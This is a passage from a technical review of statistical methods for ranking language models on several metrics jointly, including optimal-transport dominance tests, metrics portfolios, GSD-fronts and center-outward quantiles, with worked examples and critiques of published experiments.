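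The average ratios can look more precise than they are, even before the Borda count. In the ranking of 12 language models by Rioux and colleagues, the average ratios for stablelm-tuned-alpha-7b and mpt-7b differ by only 0.0007, and the published table has no margins of error.

### How quickly the error shrinks

With continuous scores on nine metrics, increasing the sample from 100 to 5,000 outputs divides the error by about 7 with a fixed penalty (a rate of $n^{-1/2}$), but only by about 1.5 with exact transport (a rate of $n^{-1/d}$, where $d = 9$).

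The constant in the faster rate depends on the number of metrics and on λ. The proof by Rioux and colleagues bounds several derivatives, five for nine metrics, and each differentiation can introduce another factor of 1/λ. With λ = 0.1, five such factors multiply to 100,000. These are worst-case bounds, so the real error may be far smaller, but the theorem does not give a sample size at which the normal approximation becomes accurate.

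A large λ keeps the constant small but increases the bias. With nine metrics, the main term in the paper's bound on the bias falls below 0.01 only when λ is about 0.0001. With a penalty that small, the calculation is close to exact transport, and the estimate effectively converges at the slow rate again. An evaluator who wants a precise estimate therefore has to accept a distorted ratio.

Two checks on the actual data are more useful than the theoretical rates. One is to recompute the ratio on random subsets of 500, 1,000 and 2,000 prompts. If the average ratio keeps drifting as the subsets grow, the full sample is probably still too small. The other is to split one model's outputs at random into two halves and compute the total difference between them with the exact hinge cost. The true difference is zero, so any measured difference is sampling noise. If the halves differ by 0.05 and the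 two models differ by 0.08 at the same sample size, much of the apparent difference between the models is noise.

### The power experiment

Rioux and colleagues measured the error rates of the relative test on artificial data with 10, 20 and 50 metrics, averaging over 100 repetitions. They generated the scores as in their experiment on β and λ, with each of Y's scores moving up from X's with probability 0.65. Y is better on average, so a good test should rank Y above X.

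The relative test for two models only compares their total means, so the required sample size is easy to estimate. Y leads by 0.15 on each metric. If the samples of X and Y are independent, detecting this lead at the 5% level with 80% probability takes about 64 outputs per model with 10 metrics, 32 with 20 and 13 with 50. More metrics reduce the number of outputs needed because each one adds independent evidence in Y's favour. Real metrics overlap, and models often lead on some and trail on others, so the experiment is not good evidence that a real comparison on 50 metrics needs few outputs.

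It also cannot show whether the test keeps to its 5% error rate. The only possible false win is for X, which is clearly worse, so false wins would be very rare even with a badly calibrated cutoff. Setting the probability to 0.5 would be a better check, because the models would then have equal means. That check would need more than 100 repetitions, because with 100 the estimate of a 5% error rate has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points.

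### Sample sizes for pass/fail metrics

With pass/fail metrics, an evaluator can check joint dominance directly by comparing the models on every upper set. The number of upper sets grows very quickly, but the sample size needed to correct for testing them all does not:

| Metrics | Upper sets to check | Bonferroni multiplier | Outputs needed, relative to one test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2.24 | 1.5 times |
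| 3 | 18 | 2.77 | 2.1 times |
| 4 | 166 | 3.43 | 3.0 times |
| 5 | 7,579 | 4.36 | 4.4 times |

The last column is based on an 80% chance of detecting a given difference on one upper set. This correction applies when showing that A does *not* dominate, which takes only one clear violation.

Showing that A dominates is harder, because A must be at least as good on every upper set. If the models are truly equal on any of them, no amount of data will establish A's lead there, which is another reason to use a tolerance.

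The required sample size usually depends more on the smallest difference to be detected than on the number of metrics. In the harmless/helpful example, 64% of A's outputs pass both checks, compared with 80% of B's. With independent samples, about 95 outputs per model give an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% level. Detecting A's lead on harmlessness, 82% to 80%, with the same probability requires about 4,750 outputs per model.

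### Rare harms

If a model has no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its true failure rate is the rate p for which $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, which is about 3/n when n is large. The limit is about 1% after 300 outputs with no failures, and about 0.06% after 5,000. Repeated runs of the same prompt are not independent, so they give less information about the failure rate than the same number of new prompts.

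Comparing two rare rates takes even more data. For an 80% chance of telling 0.1% from 0.2% with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the evaluator needs about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.001\times0.999+0.002\times0.998)}{0.001^2}\approx 23{,}500$$

outputs per model. With 5,000 per model, the expected counts are 5 and 10 failures, and the chance of detecting the difference is only about 25%.

The bootstrap is misleading when a model has no failures in the sample. Every resample then has no failures either, so the estimated failure rate appears to have no sampling error. The evaluator should use the 3/n limit for that metric instead.

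Using prompts that are more likely to cause failures can reduce the sample size needed. If the two models fail on 10% and 20% of a set of adversarial prompts, about 200 outputs per model are enough to detect the difference. But the result applies only to those prompts, and a model that resists attacks better may not be safer in ordinary use.

### Incomparable or too little data?

When neither test finds a winner, the models may be incomparable or the sample may be too small. Confidence intervals in both directions can distinguish these cases. The table shows some possible results for a tolerance of 0.2, using the plain hinge and 90% intervals, which leave 5% on each side.

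| A over B | B over A | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05–0.15 | 0.85–0.95 | A almost dominates B |
| 0.35–0.50 | 0.50–0.65 | Neither almost dominates |
| 0.12–0.40 | 0.60–0.88 | Either A almost dominates or neither does |
| 0.10–0.90 | 0.10–0.90 | Too little data to rule anything out |

The result "neither almost dominates" requires both intervals to be entirely above the tolerance. The evaluator must compute both intervals with the squared hinge or a penalty, but only one with the plain hinge, because then each interval is the mirror image of the other.

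In the harmless/helpful example, the true ratio for A over B is 0.44, and the standard error of its estimate is about $1.34/\sqrt{n}$ with independent samples. About 190 outputs per model give an 80% chance of showing that neither model almost dominates at a tolerance of 0.2. At a tolerance of 0.5, A would win because its ratio is below one half, but only with about 3,500 outputs. The relative test also uses a threshold of 0.5 when comparing two models, so with enough data it would name A the winner even though neither model comes close to dominating.

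### Planning with a pilot

A pilot of a few hundred prompts can show how many the full test needs. The evaluator treats the pilot data as if they were the whole population and proceeds as follows:

1. Draw n prompts with replacement, keeping both models' rows for each prompt.
2. Run the whole test on them and record the verdict.
3. Repeat a few hundred times, and count how often each verdict occurs.
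4. Increase n until a clear verdict occurs at least 80% of the time.

A quicker method is to multiply the pilot's standard error by the square root of the pilot's sample size divided by the new one. If 300 prompts give a standard error of 0.08, 5,000 should give about 0.08 × √(300/5,000) = 0.02. For an 80% chance of passing, the true ratio must be below the tolerance by about 2.5 standard errors, which is 0.05 here.

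The difference in a pilot may be much larger or smaller than the true one, so planning for the smallest difference that would affect the decision is safer. The software package by Ulmer and colleagues includes a simulation of this kind for a single metric. It raises every score in a sample by a constant factor, repeatedly resamples the original and raised scores, tests them against each other, and reports how often the test detects the change. For a joint test, the evaluator could do the same with one metric at a time.

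If a harm never occurs in the pilot, the evaluator cannot use the pilot to plan for it and needs the formulas for rare harms instead. The evaluator should also fix the final sample size before running the test, because adding prompts until the result becomes significant raises the chance of a false win well above 5%.

### Computing cost

Comparing 12 models with 1,000 bootstrap resamples means computing a ratio for each of the 132 ordered pairs 1,001 times, once on the original data and once on each resample. Each ratio requires solving two transport problems, for a total of about 264,000.

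With 5,000 outputs per model, the cost matrix takes 100 megabytes in single precision. One pass of Sinkhorn's algorithm reads the matrix twice, which takes about 0.1 milliseconds on the A100 graphics processors that Rioux and colleagues used. If each problem needs 500 passes, the whole analysis takes about four hours on one processor. A small λ can require many more passes, and double precision roughly doubles the time. An exact solver that took 10 seconds per problem would need a month for the same analysis.

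By comparison, Nitsure and colleagues ran their tests for single scores, which only need sorting, on 12 models with 5,000 outputs each and 1,000 resamples. This took 17.7 seconds on two processor cores.

Several shortcuts make the joint test cheaper:

- The total difference is the same in both directions, so each pair needs it only once. With the logistic cost, the shortfall in one direction also follows from the other and the mean scores. Together these halve the number of problems.
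- Drawing a prompt twice is the same as giving its rows double weight. The evaluator can therefore compute each pair's cost matrix once and change only the weights.
- With 200 resamples instead of 1,000, the standard error is still accurate to within about 5%.

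## Comparing the joint test with a single combined score

The main alternative to a joint test is to combine each output's scores into one number and compare the models on that. Nitsure and colleagues ranked language models this way, using single-metric dominance tests. This approach takes much less computation and avoids the slow convergence of optimal transport when there are many metrics. However, van der Laag, Wang and colleagues argue in *Center-Outward q-Dominance* that reducing several objectives to one number loses information and is unreliable.

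If the combined score never falls when a metric rises, joint dominance implies first-order dominance on the combined score. The converse does not hold, so a win on a combined score holds only for evaluators who accept that way of combining the metrics.

### Mean win rate

Many leaderboards combine metrics through the mean win rate. A model's win rate on one metric is the share of the other models with a lower mean score, and the mean win rate averages this over the metrics. Nitsure and colleagues also describe a per-prompt version, which is the share of prompts on which a model scores at least as high as its best rival.

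Both versions count wins and ignore their size. Suppose model A averages 0.81 on each of three capability metrics and 0.20 on safety, while model B averages 0.80 on each capability metric and 0.90 on safety. A's mean win rate is 75% and B's is 25%, even though A leads by only 0.01 on each capability metric and trails by 0.70 on safety. A model's mean win rate also depends on which other models are in the pool.

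### The metrics portfolio

Nitsure and colleagues combine the metrics into what they call a metrics portfolio, a term they borrow from finance. They first convert each score to its percentile among all models' scores on that metric. The combined score is then a weighted geometric mean:

$$R(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{d}F_i(x_i)^{w_i},$$

where $F_i(x_i)$ is the percentile on metric i and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. A geometric mean penalizes uneven outputs. With two equally weighted metrics, percentiles of 0.9 and 0.1 give a score of 0.3, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.5.

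The penalty for doing badly on one metric is weak when there are many. With nine equal weights, an output at the 1st percentile for safety and the 90th for the other eight metrics scores 0.55, while an output at the median on all nine scores 0.50.

Nitsure and colleagues call this version the independent copula because multiplying percentiles gives the joint distribution that independent metrics would have. Like Rioux and colleagues, they describe it as ignoring the dependence between metrics. The formula does ignore it, but the dependence still affects the resulting ranking because the formula combines scores from the same output.

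The harmless/helpful example shows the difference. Across both models, 19% of outputs fail each check, so a fail becomes 0.19 and a pass becomes 1:

| Output passes | Portfolio score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| both checks | 1.00 | 64% | 80% |
| one check | 0.44 | 36% | 0% |
| neither | 0.19 | 0% | 20% |

B has the higher mean, 0.84 to 0.80, and A's squared violation ratio on the portfolio is 0.81. If the two checks were independent in both models and each model's pass rates stayed the same, A would dominate and its ratio would be 0, so dependence between the checks is enough to change the winner. B's higher rate of passing both checks makes it win on the portfolio, but in the exact joint order it only stops A from dominating.

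The second version, the empirical copula, scores an output by the share of all pooled outputs that it beats on every metric. This score uses the observed dependence between metrics directly but needs a lot of data. If nine metrics were independent, an output at the median on all of them would beat only 0.5⁹, or 0.2%, of the pool. With 100 outputs from each of 12 models, that is about two outputs, so the score would be very noisy. It is also slow to compute. Nitsure and colleagues report 1.5 hours for 5,000 prompts, compared with 0.87 seconds for the independent version.

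### Second-order dominance and the worst outputs

Once there is a single score, an evaluator can also use a weaker order that suits people who worry about bad outcomes. The tail value at risk at level p is the average of the worst share p of a model's outputs:

$$\mathrm{TVaR}_X(p)=\frac1p\int_0^p Q_X(s)\,ds.$$

Model A second-order dominates model B if A's tail value at risk is at least B's for every p. Equivalently, every risk-averse evaluator rates A at least as highly as B. A risk-averse evaluator values each extra point no more than the one before it.

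Suppose A's marks on five answers are 5, 6, 7, 7 and 7, and B's are 3, 6, 6, 8 and 9. Neither first-order dominates, because A has the better worst answer and B has the better best one. The averages of the worst answers are:

| Worst answers included | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 5.50 | 4.50 |
| 3 | 6.00 | 5.00 |
| 4 | 6.25 | 5.75 |
| all 5 | 6.40 | 6.40 |

A is never behind, so it second-order dominates B. First-order dominance always implies second-order dominance, and for a single pass/fail metric the two are the same.

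A simpler way to account for risk is to subtract the standard deviation from the mean, but this can reject a model that is at least as good at every percentile and better at some. Suppose B always scores 1, while A scores 1 on 90% of outputs and 11 on the rest. A's mean is 2 and its standard deviation is 3, so A's combined score is −1 and B's is 1. Subtracting a measure based only on low scores, such as the average shortfall below the mean, avoids this problem.

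The tail of a combined score can still exclude the outputs that a safety evaluator cares about. The output described above, at the 1st percentile for safety but the 90th for every other metric, would not have one of the worst portfolio scores. An evaluator concerned about severe safety failures should compute the tail value at risk on the safety metric itself.

The choice of combined score can also decide the result. In the harmless/helpful example, A second-order dominates B on the plain average of the two checks, but it cannot do so on the portfolio score because B has the higher mean there.

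The published joint test has no risk-averse version. Rioux and colleagues suggest extending it to the multivariate Lorenz order, which is designed for risk-averse choices, but leave this to future work.

### The instruction-following experiments

Both research groups tested their methods on Mix-Instruct, a dataset of instructions with reference answers and responses from 12 language models. Nitsure and colleagues used eight automatic metrics, including BLEU and BARTScore, on 5,000 test prompts to measure how far the models' responses deviate from the instructions.

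Both groups used ChatGPT's comparisons of pairs of responses in place of human judgment. For each pair, ChatGPT could prefer either response, call both good or call both bad. In Nitsure and colleagues' scoring formula, "both good" and "both bad" each add 0, so a response's score is twice its wins minus twice its losses. Every response therefore scores 0 whether all the models fail on a prompt or all succeed, which is a serious limitation when the scores are used to evaluate methods meant to detect bad outputs.

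The rank of Google's Flan-T5 varied most between methods. It came sixth by mean win rate on the portfolio, but 11th under first-order dominance and last under second-order dominance. It also came last or second to last in ChatGPT's comparisons. Nitsure and colleagues attribute its high rank by win rate to counting wins without considering how bad the worst scores are.

Rioux and colleagues later ran the joint test on the same prompts with nine metrics, using between 100 and 5,000 outputs per model. They set β to 0.2 and λ to 0.1, and ranked the models with the relative test. They measured each ranking's agreement with ChatGPT's using Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. They report that the joint ranking agreed best, the independent portfolio came slightly behind, and the empirical version needed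 far more data.

The two groups' published rankings for 5,000 prompts show a smaller advantage. The table compares these rankings with ChatGPT's first-order ranking. All use eight metrics except the joint test, which uses nine.

| Method | Flan-T5's place | Pairs in the opposite order, out of 66 | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean win rate on the portfolio | 6 | 16 | 0.52 |
| First-order, portfolio | 11 | 7 | 0.79 |
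| Second-order, portfolio | 12 | 7 | 0.79 |
| First-order, each metric separately, then merged | 8 | 11 | 0.67 |
| Second-order, each metric separately, then merged | 12 | 6 | 0.82 |
| Joint test | 12 | 7 | 0.79 |

The joint test clearly beats mean win rate here but ties with both portfolio rankings. The method with the best agreement ranks the models on each metric separately and then merges the rankings, so it uses no information about dependence between the metrics. It beats the joint test by only one pair of models, which is too small a difference to mean much.

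The two portfolios' results are similarly close. Under second-order dominance, Nitsure and colleagues found that the empirical portfolio agreed better with ChatGPT than the independent one did, and suggested that dependence between metrics was helping. But both had a tau between 0.70 and 0.75. With 12 models, reversing the order of one pair changes tau by 0.03, so the gap is at most one or two pairs.

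The experiments also provide little evidence about safety. The named metrics measure similarity to a reference answer, the models date from 2023 or earlier, and the results are judged by their agreement with another language model, ChatGPT. That standard could even reward a shared mistake, such as a preference for fluent answers that are wrong.

### Does dependence explain the joint test's result?

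Rioux and colleagues hypothesize that the joint test agreed best with ChatGPT because it captures dependencies between metrics. Their comparison with the independent portfolio cannot establish this, because the portfolio ranking is also affected by these dependencies.

The settings are also a reason for doubt, because the joint ratio reduces to a comparison of means when β times the typical gap between scores is small. The 12 average ratios are all close to one half, which is consistent with a small product, although the paper's description of the experiment does not include the scaling of the nine metrics.

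If each metric had a standard deviation of 1, dependence could hardly have affected the ranking. Without the penalty, dependence changes a ratio's distance from one half only by changing the total difference in the denominator. For two similar models, a gap of z on one metric adds about 1.386 + 0.01z² to that total at β = 0.2. The average of z² is close to 0 under the best possible matching and 2 under random matching, so the total can vary by only about 1.4%. This would move the published average ratios by less than 0.001, which is smaller than 10 of the 11 gaps between neighbouring models. Dependence could matter more with scores on a wider scale.

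A shuffling experiment would test the hypothesis directly:

1. Compute the joint ranking on the original data, along with the portfolio ranking and a ranking by total mean score.
2. For each metric, choose a random reordering of the prompts and apply it to that metric's scores for every model. Use a different reordering for each metric.
3. Recompute all three rankings and their agreement with ChatGPT's original ranking.
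4. Repeat this about 100 times, then run the whole experiment again with a larger β and with the exact hinge cost.

Shuffling leaves every marginal distribution unchanged but removes the dependence between metrics. Using the same reordering for all models keeps their scores on each metric paired by prompt. If the joint ranking agrees with ChatGPT just as well after shuffling, dependence cannot explain that agreement. If agreement falls clearly and consistently, dependence probably contributed to it. Shuffling cannot change the ranking by total mean, so any change in that ranking would indicate a bug in the code.

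In the harmless/helpful example, removing the dependence changes the exact hinge ratio for A over B from 0.44 to 0, but the logistic ratio at β = 0.2 stays at 0.499. A shuffling experiment that used only the published settings could therefore show no effect even where dependence matters, so the last step is necessary.

### The toxicity experiment

Nitsure and colleagues also compared the toxicity of text from five models. They used about 10,000 toxic prompts and 10,000 non-toxic ones, and sampled 10 completions per prompt from each model. Perspective API, an automatic toxicity classifier from Google, gave each completion six scores: toxicity, severe toxicity, identity attack, insult, profanity and threat. They scored each completion both alone and together with its prompt.

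These are the rankings under second-order dominance on the independent portfolio, where 1 is the least toxic:

| Prompts | Text scored | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B | MPT-30B | Falcon-40B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | completion | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Toxic | prompt and completion | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Non-toxic | completion | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Non-toxic | prompt and completion | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
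| Both | completion | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Both | prompt and completion | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 |

The ranking depends heavily on the choice of prompts and on which text the classifier scores. On toxic prompts, Llama 2 70B ranks fourth when the classifier scores only the completion and first when it scores the prompt as well.

Oddly, Falcon-40B ranks last on each set of prompts but fourth or second on the two combined, and the merged per-metric rankings show the same pattern. Each model answered the same mix of prompts, so if every other model dominated Falcon on every metric in both sets, they would also dominate it on the combined data. Either Falcon's losses within the sets were far from clear dominance, or the published tables contain an error.

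The experiment is less informative for choosing between methods than its size suggests. The independent and empirical portfolios gave the same rankings, but the six metrics are closely related and come from one classifier, so the way they are combined has little effect on the rankings. None of the metrics measures helpfulness, so a model could also do well by producing bland or irrelevant text.

The problem with subtracting a standard deviation appears in the data. For identity attacks in completions of non-toxic prompts, that method put Llama 2 7B ahead of MPT-30B, while second-order dominance put MPT-30B first.

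### Between one combined score and every possible one

More recent methods let an evaluator choose a point between full joint dominance and a single combined score. Müller and Wiesel define a family of orders with a parameter γ from 0 to 1. To rank above B, A must jointly dominate B at γ = 0, but at γ = 1 it only needs a higher average on a chosen increasing score, such as the sum of the metrics. In the harmless/helpful example, A ranks above B only when γ is at least 0.8, which is close to using the combined score alone.

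Light allows the evaluator to measure gains and losses on chosen functions of several metrics, as well as on the metrics themselves, so the evaluator can reward good scores that occur together. Suppose the evaluator adds a third score to the harmless/helpful example, equal to 1 when an output passes both checks. The plain-hinge violation ratio for A over B then rises from 0.44 to 0.62, and the ratio for B over A falls from 0.56 to 0.38. Neither model dominates under the exact joint test, as before, but B is now closer to dominating.

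Light's second method starts from a list of tests, such as the share of outputs that meet each of several standards, and limits the weight each test can receive. Model A passes if its weighted average lead is at least zero for every allowed set of weights. Finding the least favourable weights only requires sorting the leads and giving the smallest ones as much weight as the limits allow.

In the harmless/helpful example, A's leads on the four upper sets are −16, 2, 2 and 20 percentage points. If no test can have more than 30% of the weight, the worst weighted average is

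$$0.3(-16)+0.3(2)+0.3(2)+0.1(20)=-1.6,$$

so A fails. It passes if the limit is below about 27.8%. An evaluator can use risk-averse tests instead, which gives a multivariate version of second-order dominance. The margin of error also has no separate term that grows with the number of metrics once the list of tests is fixed.

These papers do not test the Mix-Instruct result. Müller and Wiesel's real data are sunshine records from Rome and Siegen, and Light compares groups of online sellers. In Light's data, the group with better past performance had the higher mean on every service measure, but exact dominance failed because of a small part of the distribution of one delivery-time measure. Both of Light's methods showed that the violation was very small and which measure caused it. Neither a failed dominance test nor a combined score would show this.

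## Dominance tests for ordinal metrics and for whole benchmarks

The transport-based violation ratio adds up distances between scores, so it only makes sense when distances are meaningful on every metric. It also needs many rows of data. Severity grades have an order but no natural spacing, and a suite of benchmarks may supply only a few dozen rows. Generalized stochastic dominance (GSD) suits both cases. *Statistical Multicriteria Benchmarking via the GSD-Front* (Jansen, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2024) uses it to compare classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories) across whole data sets. A December 2025 test for continuous scores takes a different approach, but it relies on an assumption that safety scores usually violate.

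### Metrics with distances and metrics with only an order

The evaluator begins by labelling each metric as cardinal, if differences between scores are meaningful, or ordinal, if only their order is. GSD then considers every utility function u, meaning every way of valuing a score vector, that meets two conditions:

- u rises whenever one metric improves and none gets worse.
- A larger improvement is worth at least as much as a smaller one. On a cardinal metric, the difference in scores gives the size of an improvement. On an ordinal metric, one improvement is larger than another only if it covers the other's whole range. A move from grade 1 to grade 4 is therefore worth at least as much as a move from 2 to 3, but the condition does not compare a move from 1 to 2 with a move from 3 to 4.

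Model A dominates model B if A's expected utility is at least as high as B's for every such u, so the evaluator does not have to decide how far apart the grades are.

If every metric is ordinal, the second condition follows from the first, and GSD is the same as exact joint dominance. Each cardinal metric rules out some utilities, which makes dominance easier to achieve. When the possible scores fill the whole range, the conditions force u to have the form

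$$u(c,o)=\sum_j w_j c_j + b(o),$$

where c holds the cardinal scores, o holds the ordinal ones, the weights $w_j$ are positive and b is any increasing function. This is because equal improvements must have equal value, so an extra 0.1 of accuracy is worth the same at any accuracy and alongside any grade. A then dominates B exactly when its mean is at least as high on every cardinal metric and it jointly dominates B on the ordinal metrics. Only dependence among the ordinal metrics affects the verdict. Real data have gaps, which give u more freedom, so the order in a sample is somewhat stricter.

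Whether a metric is labelled ordinal or cardinal can change the result. In the harmless/helpful example, neither model dominates if both metrics are ordinal. If either one is cardinal, A dominates, because passing one metric must then add the same value whether or not the output passes the other. Calling a pass/fail metric cardinal therefore removes the disagreement that made the two models incomparable, even though the label may seem safe for a metric with only one gap.

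### The GSD-front

The GSD-front is the set of models that no other model strictly dominates. A Pareto front is also a set of undominated models, but it uses a simpler comparison. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) describes each model by its average on each criterion. A Pareto front of such averages excludes a model if another model is at least as good on every average and better on at least one.

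Jansen and colleagues compare the GSD-front with a more cautious Pareto front. It drops a model only if, on every data set, the same rival is at least as good on all metrics and better on at least one. They give this invented example, with accuracy and training time as the metrics:

| Data set | Classifier C1 | Classifier C2 | Classifier C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70, slow | 0.75, slow | 0.99, slow |
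| 2 | 0.80, medium | 0.85, fast | 0.91, fast |
| 3 | 0.90, fast | 0.91, fast | 0.85, fast |
| 4 | 0.95, slow | 0.96, slow | 0.75, slow |

C2 beats C1 on every data set, so C1 drops out. C3 beats C2 on the first two data sets and loses on the other two, so both stay in the cautious Pareto front. But GSD compares distributions, so it can match C3's results with C2's in reverse order. Three of the four pairs are then identical, and in the fourth, C3 scores 0.99 and C2 scores 0.96. C3 therefore dominates C2, and the GSD-front contains only C3.

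Jansen and colleagues prove that the GSD-front is never larger than this cautious Pareto front. Apart from ties, the front of averages is never larger than the GSD-front, because a model that dominates another under GSD also has averages at least as high as the other's, whatever increasing numbers the evaluator assigns to the grades. When both metrics in the harmless/helpful example are ordinal, only A is on the front of averages, but both models are on the GSD-front.

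Being on the front is weak evidence that a model is good overall. If a model that refuses every request has the highest harmlessness score, no other model can dominate it, even though it is useless.

### Estimating the front and testing a model's place in it

The estimate uses A's smallest lead over B in average utility across all compatible utilities, on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$d(A,B)=\inf_u\big\{\text{average of }u\text{ for }A-\text{average of }u\text{ for }B\big\}.$$

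A dominates B in the sample if d(A,B) is at least 0. A linear program finds this value, but its constraints compare pairs of improvements, so the number of constraints can grow with the fourth power of the number of distinct score vectors. The method is therefore more practical for 80 data sets than for 5,000 prompts with continuous scores.

Because noise can hide a true dominance relation, the estimator also drops a model when a rival comes within ε of dominating it and the reverse dominance fails. The estimate converges to the true front if ε shrinks to 0 no faster than $s^{-1/4}$, where s is the number of data sets, and the metrics meet a technical condition, for which one continuous metric and any number of graded ones are enough. Setting ε to $s^{-1/4}$ would give 0.33 for 80 data sets, which is very large on a scale from 0 to 1, and reaching 0.1 would take 10,000. The theorem does not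 fix the constant multiplying $s^{-1/4}$, so ε can be smaller, and Jansen and colleagues report the front with ε = 0 in their main experiment. A positive ε can also leave the front empty.

To test whether A belongs to the front, the evaluator tries to rule out that any rival B dominates it:

1. Pool the score vectors of A and B.
2. Split them at random into two groups of s, recompute d(B,A), and repeat many times.
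3. Conclude that B does not dominate A if the original d(B,A) is lower than about 95% of the recomputed values.
4. Do the same for every other rival.

If A passes the comparison with every rival, it is significantly in the front at the 5% level. This needs no correction for multiple comparisons because a single failure blocks the conclusion. The "dynamic" version of the test divides the 5% by the number of rivals and reports which rivals A passed against, so it gives a result even if A passes only some of the comparisons.

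The random splits ignore that both models ran on the same data sets, which usually makes the test miss real differences. Swapping the two models' scores within each data set would preserve the pairing.

### Checking for contaminated benchmark suites

The test treats the data sets as a random sample from some population, but nobody knows how to sample at random from all possible problems. Jansen and colleagues therefore calculate how many data sets could come from any other distribution without overturning the result. If k of the s data sets are contaminated in this way, a random split counts as evidence only if its value exceeds the original by more than 2k/(s − k). For 7 of 80 data sets, this margin is 14/73, or about 0.19. The evaluator raises k until the result is no longer significant.

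With 15 benchmarks, even one contaminated benchmark requires a margin of 2/14, or about 0.14. Published applications to classifiers used more data sets. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (2022) used 16, and the two newer experiments used 80 and 62. Each benchmark must also have a score on every metric.

### The classifier experiments

Jansen and colleagues compared seven classifiers on 80 data sets from OpenML, a platform where users share machine-learning results. They treated accuracy as a cardinal metric and sorted the other two metrics, training time and test time, into ordered categories because times depend on the computer. In the sample, a decision tree dominated four of the other classifiers, including the support vector machine (SVM). The front consisted of the decision tree, random forest and k-nearest neighbours. Both the cautious Pareto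 front and a front based on separate tests for each metric contained all seven classifiers.

They then tested whether the SVM is in the front. It passed against four of the other six classifiers, but not against the decision tree or logistic regression. The SVM is therefore significantly in the front of the group made up of itself and those four, even though it is not in the sample's front for all seven. This result would hold even if up to 7 of the 80 data sets were contaminated. When they treated accuracy as ordinal too, no pair gave a significant result, so the gain in power came from assuming that differences in accuracy are meaningful.

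The other experiment compared a newer classifier, based on compressed rules, with five established ones on 62 data sets. It measured accuracy on the original data, and used ordered categories to rate accuracy after random changes to 20% of the features or labels. None of the five comparisons was significant, so the experiment did not rule out that an established classifier dominates the new one. This is not evidence that one does.

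### An application to generated text

*Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues, 2025) applied the same test to decoding strategies, which are rules for choosing each next word from a language model's probabilities. The study used six continuations of each of 50 prompts from WikiText and Wikinews. A person wrote one, and Qwen 2.5 7B generated the other five with beam search, contrastive search, temperature sampling, top-k sampling and top-p sampling.

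The cardinal metric was Q*Text, an automatic score that combines perplexity (how predictable the text is), diversity and coherence. The ordinal metrics were ratings from 1 to 5 by two members of the research team, who did not know where each text came from. Their agreement was only fair, with a weighted kappa of 0.324, although 82.7% of their ratings were within one point of each other.

All five comparisons were significant at the 5% level, so the test placed human text in the front, meaning that no decoding strategy dominates it. This does not show that human text dominates any of the strategies, or even that it is better on average. The test did not compare the strategies with one another, so it does not rank them. If the raters systematically value different things, a source of text could stay in the front by pleasing only one rater.

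The result is also fragile, because it holds only if no more than one of the 50 prompts is contaminated, and reading so many texts in a row could easily have affected the raters' later scores. GSD needs no weights between the three metrics, but Q*Text itself contains weights that its developers fitted to other human ratings.

### Dominance by distance from a center

Ma, Liu and Zhuang, in *Multidimensional Stochastic Dominance Test Based on Center-outward Quantiles*, generalize percentiles to score vectors without having to order the vectors. They start with points in a ball of radius 1, spread evenly over all directions and over distances from the center. They then use optimal transport to match these points with the model's score vectors so that the average squared distance between matched pairs is as small as possible. The points at distance p from the ball's center map to a contour that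 encloses a share p of the score vectors.

For each p, the first-order version averages a weight over the contour:

$$M_X(p)=\text{average of }\rho(x)\text{ over contour }p.$$

By default, ρ is the distance from the origin. A dominates B to first order if A's curve is at least as high as B's for every p between 0 and 1. The second-order version adds up the weights over the region inside each contour, so first-order dominance implies second-order dominance.

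Without a penalty on the transport problem, the paper's bound on the average error of the second-order curve shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$ for two or three metrics and $n^{-1/d}$ for five or more. With a fixed entropic penalty, the error around the penalized curve shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$. If the penalty shrinks to remove the bias it introduces, the rate again depends on the number of metrics.

The null hypothesis is that A dominates B, so failing to reject it is not evidence of dominance. The two test statistics use the largest and the average gap by which A's curve falls below B's. A bootstrap gives the critical values, and its setting τ limits the calculation to values of p where the curves are close.

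The simulations cover only two or three metrics:

| Scores | Sample per model | Test level | Rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, curves equal | 1,200 | 5% | 3–10% with τ = 2 |
| Skewed with heavy tails, B's spread 20% larger | 2,400 | 10% | 24–45% |
| Three metrics, B's variance 25% larger on two | 1,200 | 10% | 96–100% |

These results are for first-order dominance, and A does not dominate in the last two rows. The version without a penalty did about as well on the normal scores, with rejection rates of 2–10% at the 5% level.

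Ma and colleagues recommend τ = 2, but their results for a mixture of normal distributions cast doubt on this advice. When they tripled the variance of one component, the first-order test detected the violation in about 20% of runs with τ = 2 and in all runs with no limit. By their formulas, a lower τ should never reduce the rejection rate, so their table or code may contain an error.

### When farther from the origin is not better

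The default weight treats distance from the origin as good in every direction, so rotating all the scores around the origin does not change how the models are ordered. Suppose nearly all of A's outputs score close to −3 on each of two metrics, and nearly all of B's score close to 1 on each. A's outputs are about 4.2 from the origin and B's about 1.4, so A "dominates" B although it is worse on both metrics.

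Most of the simulations first subtract the mean from the scores, so they compare spread rather than average quality. The paper's stock-market example also compares spread, using unexplained daily movements in two stock indices over 1,200 trading days before and after the end of 2019. The later, more volatile period dominates in both the first- and second-order versions. Ordinary second-order dominance represents risk aversion, so it would favour the calmer period if the means were equal.

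Ma and colleagues acknowledge the problem and propose a transformation for data where higher scores are better. An increasing function maps each metric to values of 0 or more, so that the worst scores lie near the origin. The method then mirrors the data across every axis to center it at the origin. They warn that the result depends on which functions the evaluator chooses.

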